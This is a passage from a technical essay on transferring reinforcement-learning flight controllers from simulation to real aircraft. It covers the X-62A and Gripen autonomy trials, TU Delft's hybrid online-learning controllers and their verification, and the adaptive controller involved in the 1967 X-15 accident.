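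The programme then moved to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), this let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more. Four developers flew their agents against simulated opponents in December 2022. The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, by which time ACE had made 21 test flights.

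Shield AI, one of the four developers, gives the fullest account of the training in *Autonomy for the World*. The company describes reinforcement learning in simulators that ran millions of dogfights a day, with the best agents facing increasingly capable opponents. Before a flight, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it began with the advantage and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. It was also tested in a detailed simulation and then on real aircraft hardware.

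*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the agents commanded stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so its flight control system constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it stable. The agent's stick commands, like a pilot's, went to this system, which determines how the surfaces move.

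Search, an Air Force test pilot, also writes that an agent is unlikely to succeed if it moves the control surfaces directly, but he supports this only with an article from a flight-simulation website. The X8 policy moved its elevons directly, so the claim cannot hold for every aircraft. It is more plausible for an unstable fighter, which leaves less time to correct a mistake.

Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety. According to DefenseMirror's *DARPA Announces First-Ever AI-Controlled F-16 In-Air Combat Tests*, the pilots could disengage the agent but did not need to during the dogfights. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off a fight. It does not explain whether software or the pilots enforced these limits.

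A safety pilot offers less protection in a dogfight than in the Citation tests, where the crew had thousands of metres of empty air in which to recover. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Test Pilot School's deputy commandant, quoted in The Debrief. If that was their closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving very little time to notice and correct a wrong turn. The team worked up to these nose-to-nose passes by flying defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones.

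### An agent above the flight controller

The one-variable aircraft from the worked example shows how a conventional inner loop makes transfer easier. Suppose the agent commands a rotation rate q_c instead of a surface deflection. The inner loop measures the actual rate q and, at each of its own steps, tries to remove a fraction k of the difference:

q(t+1) = q(t) + k·(b/b̂)·(q_c − q(t))

Here b is again the true control effectiveness and b̂ is the controller's estimate of it. After n steps, a fraction (1 − k·b/b̂)ⁿ of the original difference remains. The table assumes that k is 0.2, that the inner loop takes 20 steps for each command from the agent, and that the agent commands a rate of 10 degrees per second, starting from zero. The last column gives the result if the agent instead applied a single surface movement that would be correct if b equalled b̂.

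| b/b̂ | Rate with an inner loop | Rate with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8°/s | 5°/s |
| 1 | 9.9°/s | 10°/s |
| 1.5 | 10.0°/s | 15°/s |

The strongest aircraft responds three times as much as the weakest under direct control, but the difference is about 14 per cent with the inner loop. An agent trained on the middle aircraft would get similar responses from the other two, because the inner loop has already corrected most of the error in control effectiveness.

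The X-62A can also imitate other aircraft. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023) lists a "Model Following Algorithm" among the jet's upgrades. Such an algorithm calculates how another aircraft would respond to a command and moves the control surfaces so that the X-62A responds the same way. In the December 2022 tests, the X-62A imitated an F-16, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. If the agents had trained on a similar model of the F-16, the engineers had in effect adjusted the aircraft to match the simulator. How closely the two models agreed is not public.

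Later tests on the same aircraft give some idea of how predictable it is from above the inner loop. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that keeps a pilot within set limits by gradually blending in a safe manoeuvre. The software sends commands for roll rate and load factor, the number of g the pilot feels. A Lockheed Martin module called SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers work out the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections. The designers could therefore represent the whole pitch response with one short equation:

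dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

N is the load factor, u is the commanded value and τ is a time constant. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and the angle of attack.

A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break the limits. The software kept the jet inside its altitude band of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and on the permitted side of an invisible boundary, although the aircraft bobbed up and down mildly while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The load factor exceeded its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The equation rules out any overshoot, and Singletary and colleagues attribute this one to actuator behaviour that the model leaves out. An error this small may not matter much for an agent choosing where to fly, but engineers would need to add a margin for an agent that must keep the load below 4 g.

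The inner loop does not close other parts of the gap between simulation and reality. It cannot restore energy that the aircraft has lost, and Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed in some of their tests. An agent trained with too little simulated drag could therefore plan a turn that the real jet is too slow to complete, even if the flight controller follows every command. The inner loop also cannot correct for errors in the simulated sensors and weapons, which *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) says a combat simulator must reproduce closely, along with the aircraft.

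Nor do these flights provide much evidence about fault tolerance, because the flight controller has to keep a damaged aircraft stable.

### Retraining between flights

The fighter programmes fall between learning in flight and training once in a simulator. Engineers fly a finished agent, compare its behaviour with the simulation, revise the agent or the simulator on the ground, test again, and fly again. This lets them test each agent before it flies and still use data from the real aircraft.

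This cycle can be fast. During ACE, engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning, according to Flying. Edwards Air Force Base, home of the Test Pilot School, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. That count reflects the team's work between flights, but it doesn't measure how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a neural network without changing a line of code, and thousands of the changed lines may concern the interface with the aircraft.

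Much less information is public about the differences that prompted these changes. DARPA's programme manager said after the first flights that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In one example from Shield AI, pilots noticed that its agent closed in too fast when lining up a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

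This problem may have come from the scoring rather than the simulator's physics. An agent rewarded for gun hits will approach as fast as the scoring allows, and the scoring may have left out something that matters to pilots. In that case a perfect simulator would have produced the same behaviour, as with the racing agent at the finish line. Agents can also behave in ways that pilots dislike without the safety pilot having to take over, as happened here.

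In 2025 Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division and students at the Test Pilot School used the same cycle to develop an agent that evades missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that the project aimed to show that agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could work in flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes recreating the agent's observed flight behaviour in simulation, then developing and testing updates within hours. The company claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, the individual trials within a flight. The Aviationist (2026) notes that it is unclear how many times the team went through the cycle. An agent that worked at the first attempt would be much better evidence of transfer than one that needed repeated repairs.

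Have Remy also tested monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its performance in simulation. The results would be more informative than the number of test points, but they are not public.

Revising a simulator-trained agent calls its earlier test results into question, just as learning in flight does. A team that reprograms the aircraft overnight can rerun thousands of simulations but has little time to examine unusual cases or repeat a long hardware test. There is no public record of which tests the ACE teams repeated after each change.

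### Live sensors, standard F-16s and the Gripen E

Search explains that during ACE the agent received its opponent's state directly as data, which may amount to fewer than 100 numbers. The agent therefore did not have to find the other aircraft. A real sensor can lose its target, as an infrared camera may when the target barely stands out against the sky.

In April 2026 the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor pod that supplied live data to an agent. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. This is an advance on ACE, because the agent had to handle sensor data as well as control the aircraft. The announcement omits the number of attempts, how hard the T-38 manoeuvred and how often the pod lost track of it.

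The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft, but the Air Force and DARPA's VENOM programme has modified several ordinary F-16s to carry agents. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the first was flying under an agent's control. A kit added to each jet connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. This suggests that the agent sends commands to the F-16's existing flight control system, though DARPA does not describe them.

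In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing put an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E for combat beyond visual range. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by Saab's head of advanced programmes, describes a weekly cycle. Helsing trained each new agent for three or four days, equivalent to about 30 years of simulated flying. Saab then tested the agent in an environment such as its Gripen simulator and sent Helsing the findings for the next round. Centaur first flew on 28 May 2025, less than five months after the project started.

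By the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur was manoeuvring against a crewed Gripen D and cueing the pilot aboard its own aircraft to fire simulated missiles. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the team varied the starting distances and speeds, and in some runs switched off the data from command and control to test the agent's robustness. Nilsson gives the score between agent and human as "50/50" in May, but does not give the number of engagements.

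Saab announced in November 2026 that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents accumulate millions of simulated flight hours and learn by having their actions continuously evaluated against defined objectives. That sounds like reinforcement learning, but Saab mentions only "various AI techniques".

| Flights | Training method | What the agent commanded | Who could take over | Enforced limits |
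|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A missile evasion, 2025 | Billions of simulated missions; algorithm not public | Direct control of the aircraft; exact commands not public | Pilot on board | Not public |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Not public | Flight into an intercept position; exact commands not public | Safety pilot on board | Not public |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Not public | Flight, through the added kit; exact commands not public | Pilot, with a switch | Not public |
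| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Navigation and manoeuvres; exact commands not public | Safety pilot on board | A set combat area; enforcement method not public |
| Gripen E with Saab's agent, 2026 | Simulation; reinforcement learning not confirmed | Control of the aircraft; exact commands not public | Not public | Not public |

The announcements may simply have omitted any limits that applied during the intercepts. An Air Force statement by Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that April that tested improved safety rules on the X-62A, intended to stop an agent from breaking limits set by its operators. The statement does not mention whether those rules were active during the intercepts.

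### Demonstrations and verification

The flights show that simulator-trained agents can control a fighter well enough to complete demanding tasks, at least with a pilot ready to intervene. To verify an agent, engineers must also establish how often it would fail and under which conditions.

The 27 intercepts can illustrate the difference. Suppose, generously, that every attempt succeeded, that the same agent flew them all, and that the attempts were independent. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of 27 successes in a row is

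(1 − p)²⁷

An agent that fails one time in ten would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing these flights without a failure, so the flights don't quite rule out such an agent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Search cites Air Force guidance that treats one in ten as a high likelihood, one in 10,000 as medium and one in ten million as negligible. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive successes, or nearly 9,000 flights at the rate of the April tests.

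No programme could fly that much, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. Shield AI's simulators could run 30,000 dogfights in well under an hour, but simulated fights help only if the simulator predicts the failures that matter. The performance thresholds for ACE also concerned winning and losing, and an agent that wins 95 per cent of its fights might still fly dangerously close to its opponent in some of them.

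Retraining makes the statistics harder still, because if engineers change the agent every night, no version accumulates many flights, and a good record for the series may hide a fault introduced in the latest update. But the simulator can improve throughout the series, and its corrections remain useful when a new agent replaces the old one. Engineers could strengthen the argument by recording the simulator's predictions before each flight, measuring the errors afterwards, and checking whether they shrink in conditions not yet used for corrections. The ACE, VENOM and Gripen announcements contain no such comparison.

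Saab's Nilsson calls Centaur the first AI in a "fully certified series aircraft". Saab loaded the agent into the avionics of a production fighter and flew it in controlled airspace, which is a considerable achievement. But the aircraft's certification covers its approved design, and permission for a test flight can depend on the pilot's ability to take over. Neither shows that the agent would make safe decisions without the pilot.

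## Adding in-flight learning to a simulator-trained controller

The fighter-jet teams revised their agents on the ground between flights. A hybrid controller keeps adjusting a simulator-trained policy in flight, so it starts from tested behaviour and can still adapt to damage. Researchers at TU Delft have built three hybrids for the Citation, each adding the online learner IDHP to a different simulator-trained network.

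They tested all three only in simulation, and none had flown when the latest study appeared in March 2026. Konatala and colleagues flew a learner, iADP, on the real Citation, but it contains no simulator-trained network.

### How IDHP learns

IDHP estimates the incremental model's matrices F and G the same way iADP does. But it trains two small neural networks, an actor and a critic, whereas iADP calculates each command from a formula.

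The critic estimates the gradient of the value function, λ(x) = ∂V/∂x, which describes how the return would change if the state changed slightly. If λ for the pitch angle is −3, one more degree of pitch would lower the return by about 3. The actor uses this gradient to improve. After each step, IDHP changes every actor weight θ by

Δθ = η·[∂r/∂x′ + γ·λ(x′)]·G·∂a/∂θ

where η is the learning rate, a is the command and x′ is the next state. The last factor is the effect of the weight on the command. G converts this into an effect on the next state, and the bracket converts that into an effect on the immediate reward and on later ones. The critic learns by moving λ(x) towards [∂r/∂x′ + γ·λ(x′)]·(F + G·∂a/∂x). The second bracket describes how a small change in the present state carries over to the next one, both directly and through the actor's response.

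Suppose that, in the one-variable aircraft, a fixed controller commands u = −x/b̂ and the actor multiplies this command by a trainable weight w, which starts at 1. The controller uses b̂ = 3, but damage has cut the true b to 1. An error of 3 therefore produces a command of −1, which reduces the error only to 2. If the reward is −x², its slope at the new error is −4. With η = 0.05 and the critic's term left out, the update is 0.05 × (−4) × 1 × (−1) = 0.2. This raises the weight to 1.2 and makes commands 20 per cent stronger.

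If the estimate of G were −1, the weight would fall to 0.8 and the controller would weaken its correction when it should strengthen it. IDHP is therefore vulnerable to the mistake that caused two iADP pitch trials to fail in flight.

In *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* (2020), Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen applied IDHP to the simulated Citation. Heyer's 2019 thesis reports that the same framework learned a near-optimal policy online, with no prior model or training, and adapted to unforeseen changes in the aircraft.

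However, earlier Citation designs used IDHP only to control rotation rates and left the outer loops to PID controllers, according to *Longitudinal Flight Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2019). The 24 per cent failure rate that helped persuade Dally and van Kampen to train offline came from a design that also used IDHP agents in place of the outer PID controllers for longitudinal control.

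### Trainable layers inside a frozen network

Teirlinck and van Kampen started IDHP from a trained network. Their hybrid, SAC-IDHP, has the same cascade as Dally and van Kampen's 2022 SAC controller. The outer altitude network stays fixed, and the inner attitude network learns during flight.

They first trained both networks in the simulator for up to a million steps each. For the inner loop, they trained at least five networks and kept the best. The 2022 controller had commanded small changes in deflection to keep the surfaces from shaking, but IDHP had difficulty learning with such commands, so the new network commanded deflections directly. A training penalty discouraged abrupt changes.

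They then froze the inner network's two hidden layers, H₁ and H₂, and its output layer O, and inserted a trainable layer after each hidden layer:

command = O(ReLU(W₂·H₂(ReLU(W₁·H₁(s)))))

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The matrices W₁ and W₂ both start as the identity matrix, which also leaves its input unchanged. Since the hidden layers never output negative numbers, the hybrid's first command is exactly the one SAC would give.

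From then on, the controller repeats four operations 100 times a second:

1. It calculates a command from the frozen layers and the current W₁ and W₂.
2. It measures the aircraft's response and corrects F and G.
3. It updates the critic.
4. It uses the actor formula above to update W₁ and W₂.

The frozen layers contain what the controller learned in the simulator, but they constrain the policy only loosely. W₁ and W₂ can recombine the frozen layers' outputs in almost any way, so they could in principle turn a nose-up command into a nose-down one. Each hidden layer has 64 units, so W₁ and W₂ contain 8,192 weights in total, compared with about 5,000 parameters in the frozen layers.

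Before the main tests, the hybrid spent 60 seconds following sine-wave commands in pitch, roll and sideslip. SAC's own control movements excited the aircraft enough to identify F and G in about eight seconds. This is an advantage over iADP, which needed a fixed pattern of surface movements before it could take control. But the hybrid sometimes strayed from its commands for roughly the first 20 seconds as it learned, so Teirlinck and van Kampen recommend a controlled training task before any real manoeuvre. They saved the weights at the end of the 60-second run and started all the later tests from them.

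### Gains over SAC alone

The first row of the table gives the nMAE on the training task, and the other rows give it on climbs and descents with banked turns. Both failures began after 30 seconds.

| Condition | SAC alone | SAC-IDHP | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second training task | 10.31% | 7.41% | 2.90 |
| Undamaged aircraft | 2.77% | 2.03% | 0.74 |
| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% | 5.46 |
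| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% | 0.82 |
| Noisy, biased sensors | 2.69% | 2.00% | 0.69 |
| 5,000 m, 90 m/s | 4.71% | 1.96% | 2.75 |
| 5,000 m, 140 m/s | 2.05% | 1.75% | 0.30 |
| 2,000 m, 140 m/s | 2.27% | 2.01% | 0.26 |

The hybrid tracked better in every condition, but adapting to damage made a large difference only after the elevator failure. After the aileron failure, the hybrid's advantage was hardly larger than on the undamaged aircraft, because SAC already compensated by raising its maximum aileron deflection from about 4 to 26 degrees.

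The better tracking came with more oscillation, mainly in pitch, and most noticeably with noisy sensors. A likely reason is that the penalty for abrupt commands applied only during simulator training. In flight, IDHP's reward depends only on the tracking error, so the updates can undo some of the smoothness that SAC had learned. The noise also disturbed the incremental model, and the researchers had to filter the measurements for IDHP. The test did not include the sensor delays of the real Citation.

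All these results start from a single SAC policy. Another experiment repeated the 60-second training task 50 times, changing only the critic's random starting weights. With the study's nominal settings, 36 runs (72 per cent) succeeded. Four failed because the weights became unstable, and ten because the commands were too jerky. When the critic's starting weights were a fifth as large, all 50 runs succeeded, probably because early updates then depended more on measured errors than on a random critic. This looks like an easy improvement, though with only 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

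### A critic that estimates the spread of returns

An ordinary critic cannot distinguish a safe action from a risky one with the same average return. Suppose one manoeuvre always returns −10, while another returns −5 in 95 per cent of cases and −105 in the rest. Both average −10. A *distributional* critic also learns how the returns are spread, usually as a set of quantiles (the values below which given fractions of the returns fall). A risk measure then converts the spread into a single score that can give more weight to bad outcomes.

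Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, trained SAC with such a critic. They inserted IDHP layers into this distributional version (DSAC) as Teirlinck and van Kampen had done for SAC. They tested several starting policies, running three of each type with five random seeds. The table gives the average nMAE in pitch, roll and sideslip. The noise and failure tests all used the varying roll command.

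| Test | SAC | SAC hybrid | DSAC | DSAC hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves in pitch and roll | 20.1% | 14.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Constant attitude | 11.1% | 4.5% | 13.4% | 2.9% |
| Varying roll command | 16.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| The same, with sensor noise | 16.6% | 4.0% | 18.7% | 2.8% |
| The same, elevator 70% less effective | 18.4% | 4.1% | 22.4% | 3.2% |
| The same, ailerons 90% less effective | 28.5% | 9.1% | 28.7% | 6.1% |

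DSAC performed worse than SAC when each was used alone, but better when each was part of a hybrid. The study estimates that either hybrid has a more than 80 per cent chance of outperforming a fixed policy.

However, much of this improvement has little to do with failures. On the varying roll command, the SAC hybrid's error was already 12.5 points lower than SAC's on a healthy aircraft. The elevator failure added only 1.8 points to SAC's error. The aileron failure is better evidence of adaptation, since it added 11.9 points to SAC's error but only 5.0 to the hybrid's.

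The fixed policies left steady errors in attitude even on the healthy aircraft, and online learning removed them. The integral term of a PID controller also removes steady errors, as did the X8 team's correction to the commanded angle. None of the three Delft studies compares its hybrid with a fixed policy plus a simple correction like these, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires thousands of trainable weights.

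The noise test is also much weaker than it appears. The paper gives the standard deviation of the noise in the rotation rates as 4 × 10⁻⁷ radians per second, but Teirlinck and van Kampen list this figure as the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the researchers used the value as printed, their noise was about 1,600 times smaller than the real sensors'. This fits the results, in which neither fixed policy's average error changed by even a tenth of a point.

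In one constant-attitude run, the DSAC hybrid started from the DSAC policy with the largest error after training, and it performed worse than it did from the other starting policies. The researchers recommend choosing the starting policy carefully.

### The uncertainty-aware version

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, used another distributional method, RUN-DSAC, which scores each action by

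Q + μ·σ

where Q is the average return, σ is its standard deviation and μ sets the attitude to risk. "Uncertainty-aware" sounds cautious, but positive values of μ gave the best tracking, and the chosen policy began training with μ at 1. In the example above, the risky manoeuvre has a standard deviation of about 21.8, so it would score 11.8 and beat the safe one. This can help exploration in a simulator, where a crash costs nothing. Over the million training steps, μ fell to zero.

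Like the DSAC hybrid, this hybrid keeps only the trained policy and uses an ordinary IDHP critic in flight. It therefore doesn't use the uncertainty estimate in flight either, so nothing slows the learning when the outcome is uncertain.

The online part is much simpler than in the earlier hybrids. One trainable layer W follows the complete frozen policy:

command = tanh(W·π(s))

The tanh function keeps the command between −1 and 1, the limits of the control surface. Since the policy has three outputs and the aircraft has three controls, W should need only nine weights. The diagonal weights strengthen, weaken or reverse a surface's command, and the off-diagonal weights let one surface respond to a command meant for another.

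The thesis tested three fixed policies and their hybrids in 30-second runs with eight random seeds. IDHP alone followed the general shape of the pitch and roll commands but oscillated heavily and could not stabilise the aircraft. Each cell in the table below gives the total nMAE of the fixed policy, then of its hybrid.

| Condition | SAC | DSAC | RUN-DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 6.30% → 2.18% | 9.35% → 4.04% | 8.30% → 2.64% |
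| Elevator travel cut to ±2.5° | 8.56% → 6.81% | 10.93% → 7.25% | 9.73% → 5.99% |
| Rudder jammed at −15° | 71.84% → 35.74% | 299.55% → 24.68% | 67.07% → 28.68% |
| Horizontal tail 30% less effective | 8.68% → 3.42% | 12.96% → 5.68% | 11.96% → 4.13% |
| Icing | 6.83% → 2.45% | 9.59% → 4.36% | 8.92% → 2.94% |

The jammed-rudder test provides the strongest evidence for hybrids in the three studies. All three fixed policies failed to follow their commands, but the DSAC hybrid kept the pitch error to 6 per cent and the roll error to 3 per cent. No hybrid could correct the sideslip without a working rudder. The fixed SAC policy from 2022, however, had stayed stable with the same fault.

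The SAC hybrid had the lowest total error in three of the five conditions, including icing, although the thesis's text describes the RUN-DSAC hybrid as the most accurate in icing. The RUN-DSAC hybrid generally moved the control surfaces more smoothly.

Online adaptation sometimes made tracking worse. With limited elevator travel, it roughly doubled the sideslip error of all three policies while reducing the pitch error. When the elevator lost 90 per cent of its effectiveness, the SAC hybrid oscillated strongly and tracked worse than SAC alone. The DSAC hybrid diverged soon after the failure, and its commands reached the actuator limits. Only the RUN-DSAC hybrid improved pitch tracking, but its roll and sideslip tracking became slightly worse.

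A plausible explanation is that the weakened elevator could not remove the pitch error, so the error kept driving weight updates that could not correct it. Those updates also disturbed roll and sideslip because the weights are shared. Conventional integral controllers have a similar problem called windup, where the accumulated error keeps growing after an actuator has reached its limit.

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's results also look better than they would on a new fault, because the thesis chose its settings using the same faults it used for evaluation. It compared several ways of weighting pitch, roll and sideslip errors and chose the one that kept the aircraft under control even when the elevator worked in reverse, a fault that Teirlinck's 2022 thesis lists as a failure for plain SAC. The published averages imply a tracking error of roughly 200 per cent with the reversed elevator, so the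 hybrid kept the aircraft from diverging but hardly followed its commands.

To check the learning code, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tried each algorithm on a simple model of a cart and a ball joined by a spring. IDHP alone could not track the commands, but Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia inferred that its code was correct because the hybrids worked. This is weak evidence, since a good frozen policy could hide an error in the online part.

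### After the first update

Engineers can test a hybrid's starting policy for as long as they like, but the first update changes it. By the end of a 30-second run, the aircraft has flown about 3,000 slightly different policies, none of which anyone has tested separately. The quadrotors that retrained within seconds had the same problem.

Because each update is small, it is reasonable to treat the earlier tests as approximately valid for the first few updates on a healthy aircraft. But to recover from a serious fault, the policy has to change a great deal, so the earlier tests are a poorer guide to the policy flying the aircraft when adaptation is more useful. With a jammed rudder, the DSAC hybrid reduced an error from 300 per cent to 25 per cent, which it could do only by responding very differently from its starting policy.

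The repeated simulations are still useful as tests of the learning procedure, as the pre-flight simulations were for iADP. They show how often learning succeeded from 50 random critics, or from three starting policies with five seeds each. But they cover few faults, and the 2026 thesis leaves wind and sensor noise to later work. It also recommends a formal stability analysis of the frozen policy, the learner and the aircraft together.

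Hybrids therefore have both strengths and problems from offline and online learning. A hybrid gives sensible commands from the start, which IDHP alone does not, and it can correct errors that a fixed policy would leave. However, the result depends on which policy the simulator training happens to produce, and the online part can still oscillate, fail to converge or lose control.

### Limits on how far the policy can change

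Engineers could make the starting policy's tests more relevant by restricting how learning can change it. The simplest restriction is a low learning rate. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia found that the DSAC hybrid's failure rate rose sharply when the actor's learning rate exceeded 0.05 or the critic's exceeded 0.1. The thesis then used those two values for all three hybrids, which leaves little margin for an aircraft that differs from the simulator.

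A learning rate also limits only how fast the weights change, not how far they can eventually move. With 100 updates per second, each changing a weight by no more than 0.1 per cent, the weight could grow by at most about 10 per cent in one second, but by a factor of about 400 in a minute.

Limiting the size of the total change would give engineers something they could test in advance. In the one-variable example, multiplying the command by w has the same effect as making the control surface w times as powerful. The cautious controller with k = 0.2 multiplies the error at each step by

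1 − 0.2·w·(b/b̂)

Suppose the software keeps w between 0.5 and 4, and the aircraft's ratio b/b̂ lies between 0.3 and 1.2. The multiplier then lies between 0.04 and 0.97, so the error shrinks at every step, however the learner changes w within its limits. Engineers could check a simulator-trained policy similarly by testing it on aircraft with much weaker and much stronger controls. They would also have to vary w during the tests, because switching between two stable controllers can make an aircraft with several coupled variables unstable.

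These limits would let the controller compensate fully for a 70 per cent loss of elevator effectiveness, which requires a w of 3.3, but not for a 90 per cent loss, which requires a w of 10. A reversed elevator requires a negative w, but any negative value would make a healthy aircraft diverge, so engineers have to choose which faults the learner may correct.

None of the three studies describes such a limit. The tanh function in the 2026 hybrid keeps commands within the control surface's travel but still allows full deflection in the wrong direction. That hybrid would be the easiest to restrict because each of its few weights has a clear physical meaning, unlike the 8,192 weights inside the earlier network.

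Engineers could also stop the learning once the aircraft tracks well, then examine the resulting policy. Teirlinck and van Kampen could have done this with the weights they saved after the 60-second training task, but their controller kept learning in the later tests. Stopping the learning can also be risky, as when iADP's estimates were frozen with the wrong sign.

Teirlinck and van Kampen propose another safeguard, which is to return to the original SAC policy if learning fails. Because the SAC layers are frozen, resetting W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix restores the policy at once. But they did not test this. Something has to detect the failure first, and by then the aircraft may be in an attitude from which SAC cannot recover. SAC may also be unable to handle the fault that made learning necessary. The researchers could test the proposal by interrupting failing runs at many different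 moments in the simulator and counting how often SAC regains control.

They classified the 50 training runs afterwards by how abruptly the commands changed, and a monitor could calculate the same measure during flight as a warning signal. The 2026 hybrid instead uses monitoring to help its incremental model adapt faster. When the model's prediction error becomes large, the software resets the model's uncertainty to a high value so that F and G change faster. This helps after a sudden failure, but it also loosens the restrictions on learning when the aircraft's behaviour is least certain.

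## Certification and the record of controllers that adapt in flight

Controllers that adjust themselves in flight are much older than the learner on the Citation. On 15 November 1967, one of them contributed to the loss of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and the death of its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

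The X-15's controller adjusted one gain for each axis by a fixed rule. It did not use reinforcement learning, since it had no reward or value function. But it was difficult to verify for the same reason as reinforcement learning in flight, because engineers could inspect the rule before a flight but not the gains it would produce.

### How the X-15 set its gains

Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller set its own gains on the X-15-3, while the pilot selected the gains on the other two X-15s. A B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the highest flight with the MH-96 reached 354,200 feet. Air pressure on the control surfaces ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, so the same deflection could have hardly any effect or a very large one.

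NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96, the X-15's adaptive controller, adjusted its gain in flight. The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rotation rate, compared this with the measured rate, and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. If the oscillation exceeded a preset size, it lowered the gain.

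In the worked example's one-variable aircraft, a control input of u = −g·x multiplies the error by 1 − g·b at each step, so a steady oscillation begins when g·b reaches 2. A controller that raises g until this oscillation begins can therefore find a gain of about 2/b without estimating b.

The MH-96 flew 65 times and was mostly a success. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. Pilots found X-15-3, which carried the system, better than the other two X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. Only two persistent faults affected its performance in flight, and a pilot noticed just one of them.

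However, the method worked only while the controller could detect the small oscillation. Slack in the X-15's control linkages could hide the oscillation and let the gain drift too high. This was a particular problem during re-entry, when control effectiveness rose quickly but the gain often stayed at its maximum. In the one-variable example, if g·b is 1.8 and b doubles before g falls, the multiplier changes from −0.8, which is stable, to −2.6, which is unstable.

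Large commands also caused a problem because the control surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second. When the controller commanded a faster rate, the surfaces lagged behind, and the large signals hid the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose instead, and the oscillation sustained itself. The horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove control of the other. This briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

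### The last flight of X-15-3

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight second by second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system, and continues for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
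| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its bank angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft at high altitude |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
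| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of this sequence to the electrical disturbance rather than to adaptation. The disturbance came from equipment that nobody had been required to test for flight conditions, and it left Adams without reliable control. His main attitude instrument also had two modes, and his inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. Ground controllers had several signs of trouble but kept telling him that he was doing well. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground controllers had aborted the mission.

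The adaptive controller's role is clearest in the final 17 seconds. Adams had come out of the spin, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillating control surfaces then produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. In the slightly different account in NASA's 1971 report, saturation removed damping and effective control, so the aircraft's motions after the spin continued until they exceeded its structural limits. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but apparently forgot. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have occurred.

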